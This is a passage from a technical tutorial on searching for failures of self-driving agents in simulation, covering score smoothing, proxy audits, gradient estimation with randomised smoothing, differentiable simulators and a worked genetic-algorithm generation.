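A tester can keep the failure limit and soften the step by passing the peak error through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = (peak error − 0.75)/s.

The width s sets how gradually the score rises. With s = 0.1 m, the four bends in the example score 0.011, 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82. With s = 0.01 m, the score is almost a step function again, and the bend of 0.020 scores about 0.0000003.

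A sigmoid always rises, so it ranks roads in the same order as the peak error did, and a search that only compares roads gains nothing from it. It helps when a tester adds up scores from several bends. Suppose one road has three bends with errors of 0.4 m each, and another has three with errors of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 m. The plain sums are 1.2 and 1.0 m, so the first road ranks higher even though the car never came near the line there. With s = 0.1 m, the sigmoid sums are 0.09 and 0.63, so the road where the car crossed the line ranks higher.

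The minimum over time has a kink wherever the worst moment moves from one bend to another. The log-sum-exp formula gives a soft minimum without these kinks. For margins x₁ to x_T at T time steps, it is

softmin = −(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βx_T)).

A larger β puts more of the weight on the smallest margin. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) gives the error bounds:

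min − log(T)/β ≤ softmin ≤ min.

If three time steps have margins of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.15 m, the soft minimum is 0.101 m with β = 10 per metre and 0.1499 m with β = 100. At β = 10, the slope of the soft minimum gives the three steps weights of 2%, 37% and 61%, so a change in the second-smallest margin also affects the score. The true minimum would give the third step all the weight.

The error is larger on a real drive, which has many more steps. A 20-second drive recorded 20 times a second has 400 steps, and log(400) is 5.99, so at β = 10 the soft minimum can be 0.60 m too low. If the car kept a steady margin of 0.45 m, the soft minimum would be −0.15 m, and the drive would count as a failure even though the car never came close to failing. At β = 100 the largest possible error is 0.06 m.

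*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) counts this downward error as an advantage, because a positive soft value then guarantees that the path keeps the rule. But a negative soft value doesn't guarantee that the path breaks the rule, which is what a search for failures needs. The tester should therefore use the soft score to guide the search and the exact score to decide whether a drive failed.

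The downward error also grows with the length of the drive. Doubling the number of similar steps at β = 10 lowers the score by 7 cm, so a search could lower the score just by making the road longer. Dividing the sum inside the logarithm by T prevents this. *STLCG++* (2025) describes an alternative, a weighted average that also favours the extreme values. For the three margins above it gives 0.175 m, which is too high instead of too low. *STLCG++* also describes the common practice of starting with a small β and raising it during the optimisation, which gives smooth slopes early on and an accurate score later.

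### A smooth score can still jump

All this smoothing concerns how the score depends on the car's path. The search changes the road, and the agent sits between the two. If x(θ) is the path the car takes on road θ and g is the score computed from a path, the search sees

P(θ) = g(x(θ)).

A small change in the car's path causes only a small change in the peak cross-track error P. If the car's position in the lane never differs by more than 5 cm between two drives, the peak errors differ by at most 5 cm. But the path x(θ) can still jump when the agent changes its behaviour, and then P jumps too.

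Suppose the agent in the one-bend example slows from 15 to 10 m/s when it recognises a bend as sharp, which it does from k = 0.022. If the error grows with the square of the speed, it is 30k metres at 15 m/s and about 13.3k metres at 10 m/s. The peak error therefore climbs to 0.66 m just below k = 0.022 and drops to 0.29 m just above it. A search that compares k = 0.021 with k = 0.023 will measure a lower error on the sharper bend and move back towards gentler ones. The agent fails only from k = 0.056, a radius of 18 m. At 10 m/s and a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car can hold any bend up to k = 0.069, so the failures between these two values are fair, but the search will miss them. Replacing the maximum with a soft maximum would make no difference.

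Peltomäki and colleagues show two roads of six points each that look almost alike but have peak shares of 0.26 and 0.99. They expect a human driver to do equally well on both. The pair doesn't prove that the score jumps, because a steep but continuous rise would also produce two very different scores. A tester can distinguish a jump from a steep rise by driving a series of roads between these two. As neighbouring roads in the series get closer together, the difference in their scores shrinks if the rise is continuous, but stays large across a jump.

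Stopping the drive at the first failure distorts even a peak score, because the simulator never records how much farther out the car would have gone. The scores of failing roads then tend to bunch just above the limit, so the search can't use them to find the worst roads.

### When a high score does not mean a likely failure

A proxy can vary smoothly with the road parameters and still lead the search to the wrong roads. In the invented table below, a tester has driven each road 20 times in a simulator that doesn't repeat exactly. A drive counts as a failure if its peak error reaches 0.75 m.

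| Road | Shape | Median peak error | Failures in 20 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One long, steady bend | 0.70 m | 0 |
| B | Two bends in opposite directions | 0.60 m | 2 |
| C | Gentle bend after a long straight | 0.45 m | 7 |
| D | Tight bend near the start | 0.50 m | 0 |
| E | Straight | 0.10 m | 0 |

On road A, the agent runs wide in the same way every time but never leaves the lane. On road C, it usually slows in time, but about one drive in three goes badly wrong. A search guided by the median error would use its simulations on variants of A and rank C near the bottom.

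Blattner and colleagues, in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, object to distance-based scores for a similar reason. Frenetic guides its search by the car's distance from the lane centre (Arcaini, 2021, *Targeting failures with scenario generation*). Blattner and colleagues argue that good drivers move to the outside before turning into a bend, because this lengthens the corner and reduces the sideways force. A road may therefore score highly even when the agent is driving it correctly.

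Frenilla replaces the distance with a learned score. It uses a transformer (a type of neural network), trained on 12,561 road segments, to predict where the car will go out of bounds, and scores a road by adding up the predicted probabilities along it. Its developers drove 1,174 roads with BeamNG.AI and repeatedly drew random samples that would fit in two hours of simulation. An average sample had 798 drives, of which 509 (64%) were failures. The paper compares this with the 20 to 25 failures that Frenetic found in the earlier competition.

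Much of this gap may come from things other than the score. The researchers reused Frenetic's published figures instead of running it again. Frenilla's roads were short, taking about 9 seconds each, while Frenetic got through only about 201 roads in two hours when Peltomäki and colleagues ran it. Frenilla's failure test may also have been easier to meet. Blattner and colleagues give the tolerance as 15% of the car's area in one place and 30% in another, whereas Peltomäki and colleagues, in tests modelled on the 2021 competition, required more than 95%. Frenilla also started with a large set of earlier drives, and its two hours don't include the time spent collecting them. Many of its roads were close to ones in that set. On the validation data, its model identified only 52% of the out-of-bounds points, though it correctly classified 96% of the others.

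A fair test of the objection would run the same generator twice, once with each score, and these results don't include one. The objection seems right for roads the agent passes. It is weaker near the failure limit, because an agent that takes a wide line on purpose still has to stay in the lane, and any drive beyond the limit is a failure whatever the agent intended. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* still used peak cross-track error in 2025 because earlier studies had found it effective at triggering failures. The recent competitions don't settle the matter because they set different tasks. Shah and Pfahl (2025), in *ITS4SDC at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition Self Driving Car Testing Track*, describe a contest to select failing roads from an existing suite, and Aryan, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, describe one to prioritize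 existing tests.

Peltomäki and colleagues compared WOGAN with a slightly modified Frenetic, giving each tool 20 two-hour sessions. Over the last 80% of the roads in each session, Frenetic had the higher mean peak share, 0.65 against 0.50, but averaged 21.5 failures to WOGAN's 31.3. WOGAN drove more roads, but it also had a slightly higher failure rate, 12.3% of roads against 10.7%. A high average can come from many roads that score around 0.7, which is below the failure threshold of 0.95.

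The search can make a proxy less reliable because it favours any road that scores well, including roads that score well for the wrong reason. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, but there the optimisation was applied to the planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the path, instead of the road. The main score on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark, gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that were nearly equal on everything the score did count, except that one path in each pair ran against the direction of the lane for an average of 8.80 m. The mean difference in score was 0.00002. When developers trained the planner ReCogDrive-2B on the score, its score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, while a separate lane-keeping measure fell from 0.860 to 0.802. This doesn't always happen, as the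 planner NoRD improved on both measures.

A more finely graded score will not help if it leaves out what matters. Zhu and colleagues replaced the benchmark's pass-or-fail comfort test with three continuous versions, and a planner optimised for the original score kept its lead over its predecessor under all three.

Road tests can easily overlook an agent that stops. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) has an agent drive between two parked cars and narrows the gap step by step, repeating the drive at each width. Finishing the route and avoiding infractions conflict here, so the paper also measures how often the agent tries to continue. An agent that halted before a bend on an empty road would cause the same problem. Its cross-track error would be close to zero, so the road would look easy even though the car never reached the target.

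### Steering error on recorded images

*Two is Better Than One* explains that developers train networks like Dave-2 to minimise the squared difference between the network's steering angle and a human driver's on recorded images. Calculating the same error on new images takes little compute, so testers who would like to avoid the simulator may be tempted to use it as a proxy for closed-loop failure.

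Squared error ignores the order and direction of mistakes. Suppose one network steers 1 degree too far left in every image, and another alternates between 1 degree too far left and 1 degree too far right. Both have a mean squared error of 1. If a car with 2.7 m between its axles travels at 10 m/s for two seconds, covering 20 m, and nothing corrects the steering, it will drift about 1.3 m sideways under the first network, well past the 0.75 m margin, but only about 6 cm under the second if the error changes direction every metre.

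*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that squared error was only very weakly correlated with driving quality. Squared error identified 6 of the 12 best-driving models, while a thresholded version of relative error identified 10. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) retested the thresholded measure against a broader driving score and found a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for the measure it proposed.

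*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop and closed-loop results for recent systems. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between the closed-loop score and the distance between planned and recorded paths across seven systems, though the seven pairs of values it lists give about −0.14. A useful error measure should have a strongly negative correlation, and with seven systems neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. NAVSIM's rule-based score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, but some systems still changed order. SafeDrive, the most cautious of the eight, came third on the open-loop score and fifth in closed-loop driving, where slow driving and running out of time are penalized.

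These studies rank different agents on the same tests, whereas a road search needs to rank roads for a single agent. A measure could do well at one task and badly at the other. An invented road also has no human recording to compare with, so a tester would have to render images along the centre line and compute the correct steering from the road's shape. Like any open-loop test, this would not test whether the agent can recover after drifting. Steering error might still help in choosing which roads to simulate first, if a check on actual drives supports it.

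### Auditing a proxy on held-out drives

Before relying on a proxy, a tester can check it on held-out roads, which weren't used to choose its formula or weights. These should include both random valid roads and roads from late in an earlier search, because a score that works on ordinary roads may fail on roads that a search has optimized for high scores. Testing a hundred roads with three drives each takes 300 runs, or about three hours of simulation.

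The proxy and the verdict should come from different drives. If failure means a peak error above 0.75 m and the proxy is peak error, the two will agree perfectly on any one drive, and the audit will be uninformative. The tester can compute the proxy from the first drive on each road and the failure rate from the other two. If the simulator repeats exactly, separate drives don't help, but the tester can make several small random changes to each passing road and count how many of the altered roads fail. This test is also closer to how a search uses the score, which is to decide which passing road to change next.

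The tester first computes the rank correlation between score and failure rate by ranking the roads on each, giving tied roads their average rank, and calculating the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. For the five invented roads it is −0.11, so the proxy is useless there. Because most roads usually have no failures, it also helps to check how often a randomly chosen failing road outscores a randomly chosen road that never failed. In the table, this happens in three of the six pairs, which is no better than chance.

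A search mostly works with its highest-scoring roads, so precision among those roads matters more than the order of the rest. Suppose the agent fails on 10 of the 100 held-out roads, and 6 of those 10 are among the 20 with the highest scores. Precision in the top 20 is then 30%, three times the failure rate for the whole set. With only 20 roads, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

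The tester should then watch the drives on the 14 high-scoring roads that passed. If the agent ran wide in a controlled way, the objection from Blattner and colleagues applies, and a score that accounts for sideways speed may work better. If the car was partly over the line but within the tolerance, the proxy and the failure test are measuring different things. The tester should also watch the drives on the four failing roads outside the top 20, because a search would probably have discarded them. Their scores could be low because the car stopped short of the target or because the agent fails only on some drives. Retraining the agent can change any of these patterns, so the tester has to repeat the audit for each new version.

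## Smoothing with noise and estimating gradients

Randomised smoothing gives the search a slope by averaging the yes-or-no verdict over many slightly altered copies of the road, whereas a proxy measures something other than failure. In the one-bend example, the agent passes at k = 0.020 and on all bends close to it. If a tester adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the curvature, about 16% of the altered bends reach 0.025, where the agent fails. Starting from k = 0.021, the share is 21%. The share rises as the bend tightens, which gives the search a direction to follow.

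### A slope from pass-or-fail results

For noise of width σ, the smoothed objective is

F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σz)],

where z holds one independent draw from a standard normal distribution for each road parameter, and E means the average over those draws. To find the slope, write the average as an integral over the altered road y = θ + σz:

F_σ(θ) = ∫ F(y) p(y − θ) dy,

where p is the density of the noise. The road θ now appears only inside p, so nobody has to differentiate F. The derivative of p(y − θ) with respect to θ is p(y − θ)(y − θ)/σ², and y − θ equals σz, which gives

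∇F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σz) z]/σ.

A tester can estimate this by driving N altered roads and averaging F(θ + σz) z/σ. It is called the zeroth-order estimate because it uses only values of F. Le Lidec, Montaut and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting differentiable physics with randomized smoothing*, give the same formula and trace the idea to older work on optimising functions whose inner workings are unknown. (Evolution strategies, a family of gradient-free search methods, use similar estimates.)

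Suppose the tester starts from k = 0.020 and draws z = 0.4, −0.8, 1.3 and −1.5. The altered bends have curvatures of 0.022, 0.016, 0.0265 and 0.0125, and the agent fails only on the third. That run contributes 1.3/0.005 = 260 and the others contribute zero, so the estimate is their average, 65. The true slope of the smoothed objective is 48.4.

Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the average gradient estimate, because the noise averages to zero, but it can reduce the scatter. Suh and colleagues subtract the score of the unaltered input. On a road the agent passes, that score is zero, so the subtraction has no effect.

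### What the slope costs when failures are rare

Let a be the distance from the bend to the failure threshold in standard deviations of the noise, a = (0.025 − k)/σ. Let φ(a) be the standard normal density at a, and Q(a) the chance that a draw exceeds a. The true slope is φ(a)/σ. A single run contributes z/σ if the agent fails and zero if it passes, and the mean square of that contribution is (aφ(a) + Q(a))/σ². The number of runs needed for a standard error equal to a fraction r of the slope is therefore

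N = [aφ(a) + Q(a) − φ(a)²] / [r²φ(a)²].

At k = 0.020, a is 1, φ is 0.242 and Q is 0.159. A 10% standard error then requires N = 0.342/(0.01 × 0.0585), or about 580 runs. At k = 0.010, a is 3, φ is 0.00443 and Q is 0.00135. The same standard error then requires N = 0.01463/(0.01 × 0.0000196), or about 74,500 runs. The table adds two more bends and assumes 35 seconds per run.

| Curvature k | Chance that an altered bend fails | Slope | Runs for a 10% standard error | Simulation time | Failures among those runs |
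|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 50% | 79.8 | 210 | 2 hours | 107 |
| 0.020 | 16% | 48.4 | 580 | 6 hours | 93 |
| 0.015 | 2.3% | 10.8 | 4,400 | 43 hours | 100 |
| 0.010 | 0.13% | 0.89 | 74,500 | 30 days | 101 |

The last column explains the others because passing runs add nothing to the sum. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of failures seen, and a 10% standard error takes about a hundred failures. At k = 0.010, the first failure takes about 740 runs on average, so a tester who wanted only one failing road would have it long before the slope estimate was accurate.

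A search can use a less precise slope estimate. A standard error of 50% takes only about 23 runs at k = 0.020, but still about 3,000 runs, or 29 hours, at k = 0.010. Subtracting the best possible constant cuts the 580 runs at k = 0.020 to about 310, but the 74,500 runs at k = 0.010 only to about 73,400.

Extra road parameters increase the number of runs needed. Suppose a road has nine parameters, each with noise of its own width, and only one affects whether the agent fails. With each parameter measured in units of its own noise, the tester at one standard deviation needs about 2,750 runs to reduce the total error to 10% of the slope, because each of the eight irrelevant parameters adds random scatter. Suh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance that also grows in proportion to the number of noisy inputs.

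Smoothing works much better on a graded score. If the tester smooths the peak cross-track error, which is 30k metres, and subtracts the unaltered road's error, 200 runs give the slope to within 10% at both k = 0.010 and k = 0.020. Smoothing is unnecessary in this example, since two runs without noise give the slope exactly, but it is useful when the graded score itself jumps.

### Choosing the noise width

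Wider noise finds distant failures in fewer runs. At k = 0.010, raising σ from 0.005 to 0.010 cuts the number of runs needed from 74,500 to about 1,460, and raising it to 0.015 cuts the number to 580. But at σ = 0.015, more than half the failures occur on bends with curvature above 0.0305, the friction limit at 15 m/s. Rejecting those bends leaves the tester with fewer failures to learn from. When the road is represented as a list of curvatures, wide noise also swings the rest of the road and may push it off the map.

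Wide noise can also help a search get past a jump in a proxy. The agent that slows down for bends starts doing so at k = 0.022, where its peak error drops from 0.66 to 0.29 m. With σ = 0.005, the smoothed error rises until about k = 0.019 and then falls, so a search that follows the slope stops there. With σ = 0.010, it rises all the way to the real failures at k = 0.056, so the search can reach them. Suh and colleagues show a similar effect for a ball thrown at a wall, where smoothing removes a small jump from the landscape.

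The drawback of smoothing is that it can move the optimum. Suppose a tester of the original one-bend agent gives invalid bends a score of zero and maximises the peak error of 30k metres. Without noise, the best bend is the tightest one allowed, k = 0.0305. With σ = 0.005, noise often makes bends near the limit invalid, so the best average score is at about k = 0.0235, where the agent passes. With σ = 0.001, the optimum moves back to about k = 0.028, where the agent fails.

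Suh and colleagues consider this caution a benefit because they are designing controllers and want to stay away from cliffs. In their task of hitting a pivoting bar with a ball, the optimum of the smoothed objective is safely short of the point where the ball misses. A tester searching for failures may want the opposite, because the worst valid road is often at an edge. But the caution helps if the tester wants failures that survive small changes to the road.

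The usual compromise is to start with wide noise and narrow it as the search proceeds. Le Lidec and colleagues do this for image rendering and for robots that touch the ground, using rules that adapt the width to the problem. They warn that narrowing too quickly brings back the problem of flat regions, while narrowing too slowly wastes iterations. Their method doesn't detect when the noise should widen again. In any case, the tester should finish by running the agent on the road without added noise, since a high average over neighbouring roads doesn't prove that the agent fails on that one.

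### When exact derivatives average to the wrong answer

If the simulator can supply exact derivatives, it seems natural to average those over the noise instead. This is the first-order estimate,

(1/N) Σ ∇F(θ + σzᵢ).

For a smooth score, the average of the derivatives equals the derivative of the average, and averaging the derivatives often gives an estimate with much less scatter than the zeroth-order one. This equality fails for a step. At k = 0.020 with σ = 0.005, the smoothed slope is 48.4, but the exact derivatives are all zero, so the estimate is zero with zero variance, no matter how many runs the tester adds.

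The zeroth-order estimate accounts for a jump in the score because it compares scores on both sides of the jump. Suh and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average even when the score jumps. Their proof for the first-order estimate requires a continuous system.

If a steep ramp replaces the step, the first-order estimate is correct on average in theory. Suppose the failure value in the example rises from 0 to 1 over a curvature range of only 0.0001, centred on 0.025. The derivative is 10,000 inside the ramp and zero outside it. From k = 0.020, about one draw in 207 lands on the ramp, so a batch of 100 runs has a 62% chance of missing it entirely. The estimate is then zero again, with no measured scatter. If exactly one run lands on the ramp, the estimate is 100, about twice the true slope.

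Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". It means that, within some event of probability at least 1 − β, the estimates cluster tightly around a value at least Δ away from the truth. Here, the event is that no draw lands on the ramp. The missing part of the average comes from rare, enormous values, so the true variance is very large even though the measured variance is tiny. In the ramp example, a 10% standard error would take about 20,600 runs, compared with 580 for the zeroth-order estimate. A narrower ramp copies the verdict more faithfully but requires more runs. The same conflict occurs in simulated friction, where a sharper switch between sticking and sliding is more realistic but leaves fewer samples with a useful derivative.

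Exact derivatives can also mislead on smooth systems. The derivative over a whole drive is built from products of the derivatives over each time step. If each step magnified a small deviation by 5%, then 200 steps would magnify it about 17,000 times. In Suh and colleagues' test on a double pendulum, which is chaotic, the first-order estimate became noisier than the zeroth-order one as the simulated time grew. An agent that steadily corrects its position should shrink deviations and avoid the problem, but an agent that starts to swerve may not.

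### Mixing the two estimates

Suh and colleagues propose a weighted average,

g = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀,

where g₁ is the first-order estimate, g₀ is the zeroth-order estimate and α lies between 0 and 1. If scatter were the only concern, the best weight would be v₀/(v₀ + v₁), where v₀ and v₁ are the measured variances. On the step, v₁ is zero, so this rule puts all the weight on the wrong answer. They therefore add a limit. If B is the distance between the two estimates, ε is a bound on the error of g₀, and γ is the error the user will accept, then α must satisfy

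ε + αB ≤ γ.

Suppose g₀ = 48, g₁ = 0, and γ exceeds ε by 5. Then α can be at most 5/48, or about 0.10, and the mixed estimate at that maximum is 43. If ε exceeds γ, the method sets α to zero.

They tested the mixture on simulated physical tasks, none of which involved driving. When one block pushed another through a soft spring, the first-order estimate did better than the zeroth-order one. With a spring 100 times stiffer, the zeroth-order estimate did better. In a tennis-like task with 21 controller parameters, the first-order method still missed many balls after training. The zeroth-order and mixed methods both learned the task, the mixed one in slightly fewer iterations. But computing a derivative takes longer than running a plain simulation, so the mixed method may not save any time.

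In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (April 2026), Onoda, Parmas and colleagues repeated these experiments and confirmed that empirical bias occurs in the original tasks with jumps. They objected to the proposed remedy because its tolerance γ had to be set separately for each task, at values from 0.005 to 100,000,000. With small batches, the method also tended to discard useful derivatives because the bound on the zeroth-order error was so wide.

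They propose a simpler test, which compares how much the score varies across the samples with how much the derivatives vary. If the score varies a lot while the derivatives hardly vary, there is probably a jump between the samples, and the method falls back on the zeroth-order estimate. One setting worked for all the original tasks. In the one-bend example at k = 0.020, a batch with several failures would correctly trigger the fallback. At k = 0.010, a batch of 100 runs has an 87% chance of containing no failures. In such a batch, the score doesn't vary and both estimates are zero, so mixing them can't help.

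Onoda and colleagues then tested the methods on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, hopping on one leg and walking on four. They made ground contact 50 times stiffer for the hopper and 10 times stiffer for the walker. Even so, weighting by variance alone did as well as the method with the extra limit, and a version that chose the weights separately at each time step did better. They conclude that scatter was the main obstacle in these tasks and bias a minor one. Choosing weights at each time step doesn't carry over directly to roads, because a road's parameters stay fixed for the whole drive.

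This changes the advice for graded scores. When a proxy is smooth over most roads, a tester can start with plain variance weighting and add a test for jumps if the search stalls. The advice for verdicts stays the same, because the crash count is a pure step function and the re-examination found that the bias is real for such functions.

### What a simulator would have to differentiate

Suppose a tester has a good proxy and wants its exact slope with respect to the road. Let xₜ be the car's state at time step t, and Dxₜ its derivative with respect to the road parameters. On flat, uniform ground, the chain rule gives

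Dxₜ₊₁ = A Dxₜ + B K (V Dxₜ + W).

Here A is the effect of the car's state on its next state, and B is the effect of the agent's action on that next state. K is the effect of the camera image on the action, V is the effect of the car's position on the image, and W is the effect of the road's shape on the image. All five can change from step to step. The car starts from the same state on every road, so Dx₀ is zero. If the simulator doesn't supply W, Dxₜ stays zero for the whole drive, as if the road's shape had no effect on the car's path, which is wrong.

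Existing differentiable driving simulators don't necessarily supply this term. Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation*, train driving agents with one called Waymax. They point out that the derivatives of later car positions with respect to the road map are all zero, because Waymax's formulas for motion don't involve the map. Its collision and off-road checks return only yes or no. The derivatives they do use link the car's position to the agent's actions, which correspond to B. To make even these derivatives usable, they had to add a small constant inside a square root and rewrite the formula that wraps angles.

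W is difficult to differentiate because a pixel's colour has zero derivative until the edge of a lane marking crosses it, and then the colour changes abruptly. Le Lidec and colleagues describe renderers that replace these jumps with blur and transparency, which gives nonzero derivatives but makes the image less like what a real camera would record. The agent has to be differentiable too. A neural network like Dave-2 largely is, but a rule-based planner like BeamNG.AI may switch abruptly between rules.

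Leaving the renderer out of the gradient has worked for traffic. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) searches for movements of other cars that cause a collision with the agent. Moving another car changes its distance from the agent directly, and also indirectly because the agent sees the car and reacts. *KING* differentiates only the direct effect, using a simple formula for vehicle motion, but still simulates the agent's reactions in closed loop. Its success rate was 20% higher than that of search without gradients. For one agent, every component was differentiable, so Hanselmann and colleagues also tried including the indirect effect. With a fixed amount of computing, the results were worse because each derivative took much longer to compute.

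The shortcut works badly for road shape, because nearly all of a road's effect on an agent depends on how the agent responds, and KING leaves that response out. Tightening the bend in the example by 0.001 moves the centre line inwards by 0.20 m at a point 20 m into the bend. A calculation that holds the car's path fixed therefore gives a 0.20 m increase in cross-track error. The true increase is 0.03 m, because the agent detects the new bend and follows it.

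When the whole chain is available, computing derivatives through it takes much less time than estimating them from repeated runs. For *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) built a differentiable simulator and renderer for camera-based driving. One run of their highway task took 0.70 seconds, or 1.72 seconds with derivatives for the 20 numbers they varied. Estimating those derivatives by changing one number at a time would take 21 runs, or 14.7 seconds. Their intersection task, with 30 numbers, took 2.22 seconds without derivatives and 6.65 seconds with them.

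They could not use an existing simulator such as CARLA, so they wrote this one, and they describe its renderer as basic. A road search in such a simulator might find failures caused by the plain images, so the tester would have to repeat the failing drives in a more detailed simulator.

### Sampling failures with and without gradients

RADIUM is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two approaches. Instead of looking for the single worst case, it draws samples from a distribution that favours conditions which are both plausible and bad for the agent:

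p_failure(φ) ∝ p₀(φ) exp(−[J* − J(φ)]₊).

Here φ is the list of conditions the search varies, p₀ is how likely they are in ordinary use, J is the cost of the drive, and J* is the cost at which the drive counts as a failure. In the simplest version, the bracket is the shortfall J* − J for a passing drive and zero for a failing one. Failures therefore keep their ordinary probability, and passing drives lose more of theirs the further they are from failing.

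The units of J affect how much more often failures are sampled. If J in the one-bend example were peak error in metres, the bend of 0.020 would fall short by 0.15 and keep 86% of its weight, so failures would be sampled only slightly more often. In units of 5 cm, the shortfall is 3 and the bend keeps 5% of its weight. The bend of 0.010 falls short by 9 and keeps about 0.01%.

A sampler that starts on this distribution can get stuck near the first group of failures it finds. RADIUM therefore multiplies the bracket by a number τ that rises from 0 towards 1, a technique called tempering. At τ = 0 the samples follow p₀. At τ = 0.1 the two bends keep 74% and 41% of their weight, so the sampler can still reach other failures by crossing regions where the agent does not fail.

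Dawson and colleagues use two samplers. Random-walk Metropolis–Hastings adds Gaussian noise to the current conditions. It accepts the new conditions if they are more probable, and otherwise accepts them with a chance equal to the ratio of their probability to that of the current ones. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm first takes a step in the direction that raises the log probability, then adds the same kind of noise and corrects the acceptance rule for the extra step. The two algorithms are identical when the gradient is zero, which makes the comparison fair. If J were only a crash count, the only gradient left would come from p₀, and it would pull the sampler back towards ordinary conditions.

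The abstract reports solutions with up to 10 times lower cost and up to 2 times fewer iterations than methods without gradients. Both figures appeared earlier in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023), where none of the tasks involved driving a car. Its main comparisons involve robots searching an area, drones flying in formation and generators supplying a power grid. "Cost" there means the score of the final design, such as how badly a power grid breaks its limits, not the amount of computation. Computing derivatives made each run take 2 to 3 times as long, so halving the iterations saves no time by itself, and the case for gradients in those tasks depends on the better final designs.

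The 2024 paper adds two driving tasks, in which the agent overtakes two cars on a highway or crosses an intersection with other traffic. The search varies what the other vehicles do but not the road, and neither paper includes a search over road shape.

Gradients helped less on the camera-based tasks, which also include a drone and a robot gripper. An existing gradient-based method did no better than an existing method without gradients, and Dawson and colleagues suspect that objects hiding one another made the renderer's derivatives unreliable. Both versions of RADIUM reached low failure rates, and the gradient version was better on some tasks. Dawson and colleagues attribute this to the acceptance step, which can reject a large move caused by a bad derivative. All the methods had the same number of samples, not the same computing time, which favours the gradient version. RADIUM also repairs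 the agent during the search, and the results are failure rates after repair, so they don't directly measure how many failures each sampler found.

There is also a theoretical argument for gradients. The number of sampling steps should grow roughly with the square of the number of parameters, if the cost is smooth and p₀ falls away steeply enough far from ordinary conditions. But the bound in Dawson and Fan also contains the factor exp(40LR²), where L measures how sharply the slope of the cost can change and R is the size of the region where p₀ may be irregular. Even if LR² is only 1, that factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The theorem describes how the work grows with the number of parameters, but it doesn't guarantee that a search will finish, and it doesn't apply to a cost with a jump.

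### When gradients are worth having

Exact gradients are useful when the score is graded, its gradient can be computed back through the agent and the renderer to the road parameters, and one run with derivatives takes less compute than the plain runs it replaces. For a road with nine parameters, estimating the gradient by changing one parameter at a time takes ten plain runs, while a run with derivatives might take as much compute as three. This saving only helps if the computed gradient points in a direction that raises the score. A tester can check this on 20 roads from an earlier search by taking a step of the usual size along each gradient and running the agent on the new road. If the score rises on at least 15 of them, the gradient is probably useful, since guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time.

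If the simulator returns only the record of a drive, or the check fails, the tester should use a graded score with a search that needs no derivatives. A zeroth-order estimate of the gradient of the crash count itself makes sense only close to failure, where a few dozen runs already include several roads on which the agent fails.

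## Searching without gradients

Random sampling is the simplest gradient-free search. It does not use the scores of roads already driven, so comparing other methods with it shows how much they gain from using those scores.

### Random sampling as the baseline

The tester draws road parameters at random, discards invalid roads and drives the rest. If a fraction p of the random valid roads fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in N runs is

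1 − (1 − p)^N.

In about 300 runs, which take three hours, random sampling has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if one road in a hundred fails, and a 26% chance if one in a thousand does. Plateaus and jumps in the score don't matter, because the method assumes nothing about the score. It works with any number of road parameters, and the runs can be done in parallel. It also estimates the failure rate for roads from the generator. If none of 300 roads fails, the tester can be 95% confident that this rate is below about 1%.

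In a fair comparison, random sampling gets the same encoding, limits and number of runs as the guided search. Moghadam and colleagues found that a plain random starting population did little to help their searches at strict failure tolerances. They therefore built a better random generator, which also varied the largest allowed angle and the segment lengths, and took 90% of their starting roads from it. Comparing such a search with plain random roads would attribute the generator's improvements to the search.

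### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a set of roads, called the population, and builds new roads from the better ones. To show one generation, we can extend the one-bend example to roads with four 20 m segments. Suppose that the cross-track error in segment i is

eᵢ = 20|kᵢ| + 10|kᵢ − kᵢ₋₁| metres,

where kᵢ is the segment's curvature and the road before the first segment is straight. A single bend after a straight still gives 30k, but a bend that reverses the previous one gives more. The score is the largest of the four errors. The car fails at 0.75 m, and a road is valid if no curvature exceeds 0.0305, the friction limit at 15 m/s.

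| Road | Curvatures of the four segments | Peak error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.015, 0.015, 0 | 0.45 m |
| B | 0.010, −0.010, 0, 0.010 | 0.40 m |
| C | 0, 0, 0.020, 0 | 0.60 m |
| D | 0.005, 0.005, 0, −0.005 | 0.15 m |

1. Selection: the program draws two roads at random and keeps the one with the higher score. It draws B and D first and keeps B, then draws A and C and keeps C.
2. Crossover: it cuts B and C after the second segment and swaps their tails. The new roads are (0.010, −0.010, 0.020, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.010).
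3. Mutation: it adds a random amount, 0.012, to the third curvature of the first new road.
4. Validity check: the result, 0.032, exceeds the limit, so the program draws again and gets 0.002, which makes the curvature 0.022. In the second road it raises the last curvature to 0.018.
5. Run and score: the agent drives both roads. The first, E, has a peak error of 0.76 m and fails. The second, F, has a peak error of 0.54 m.
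6. Replacement: the program keeps the best four of the six roads, which are E, C, F and A.

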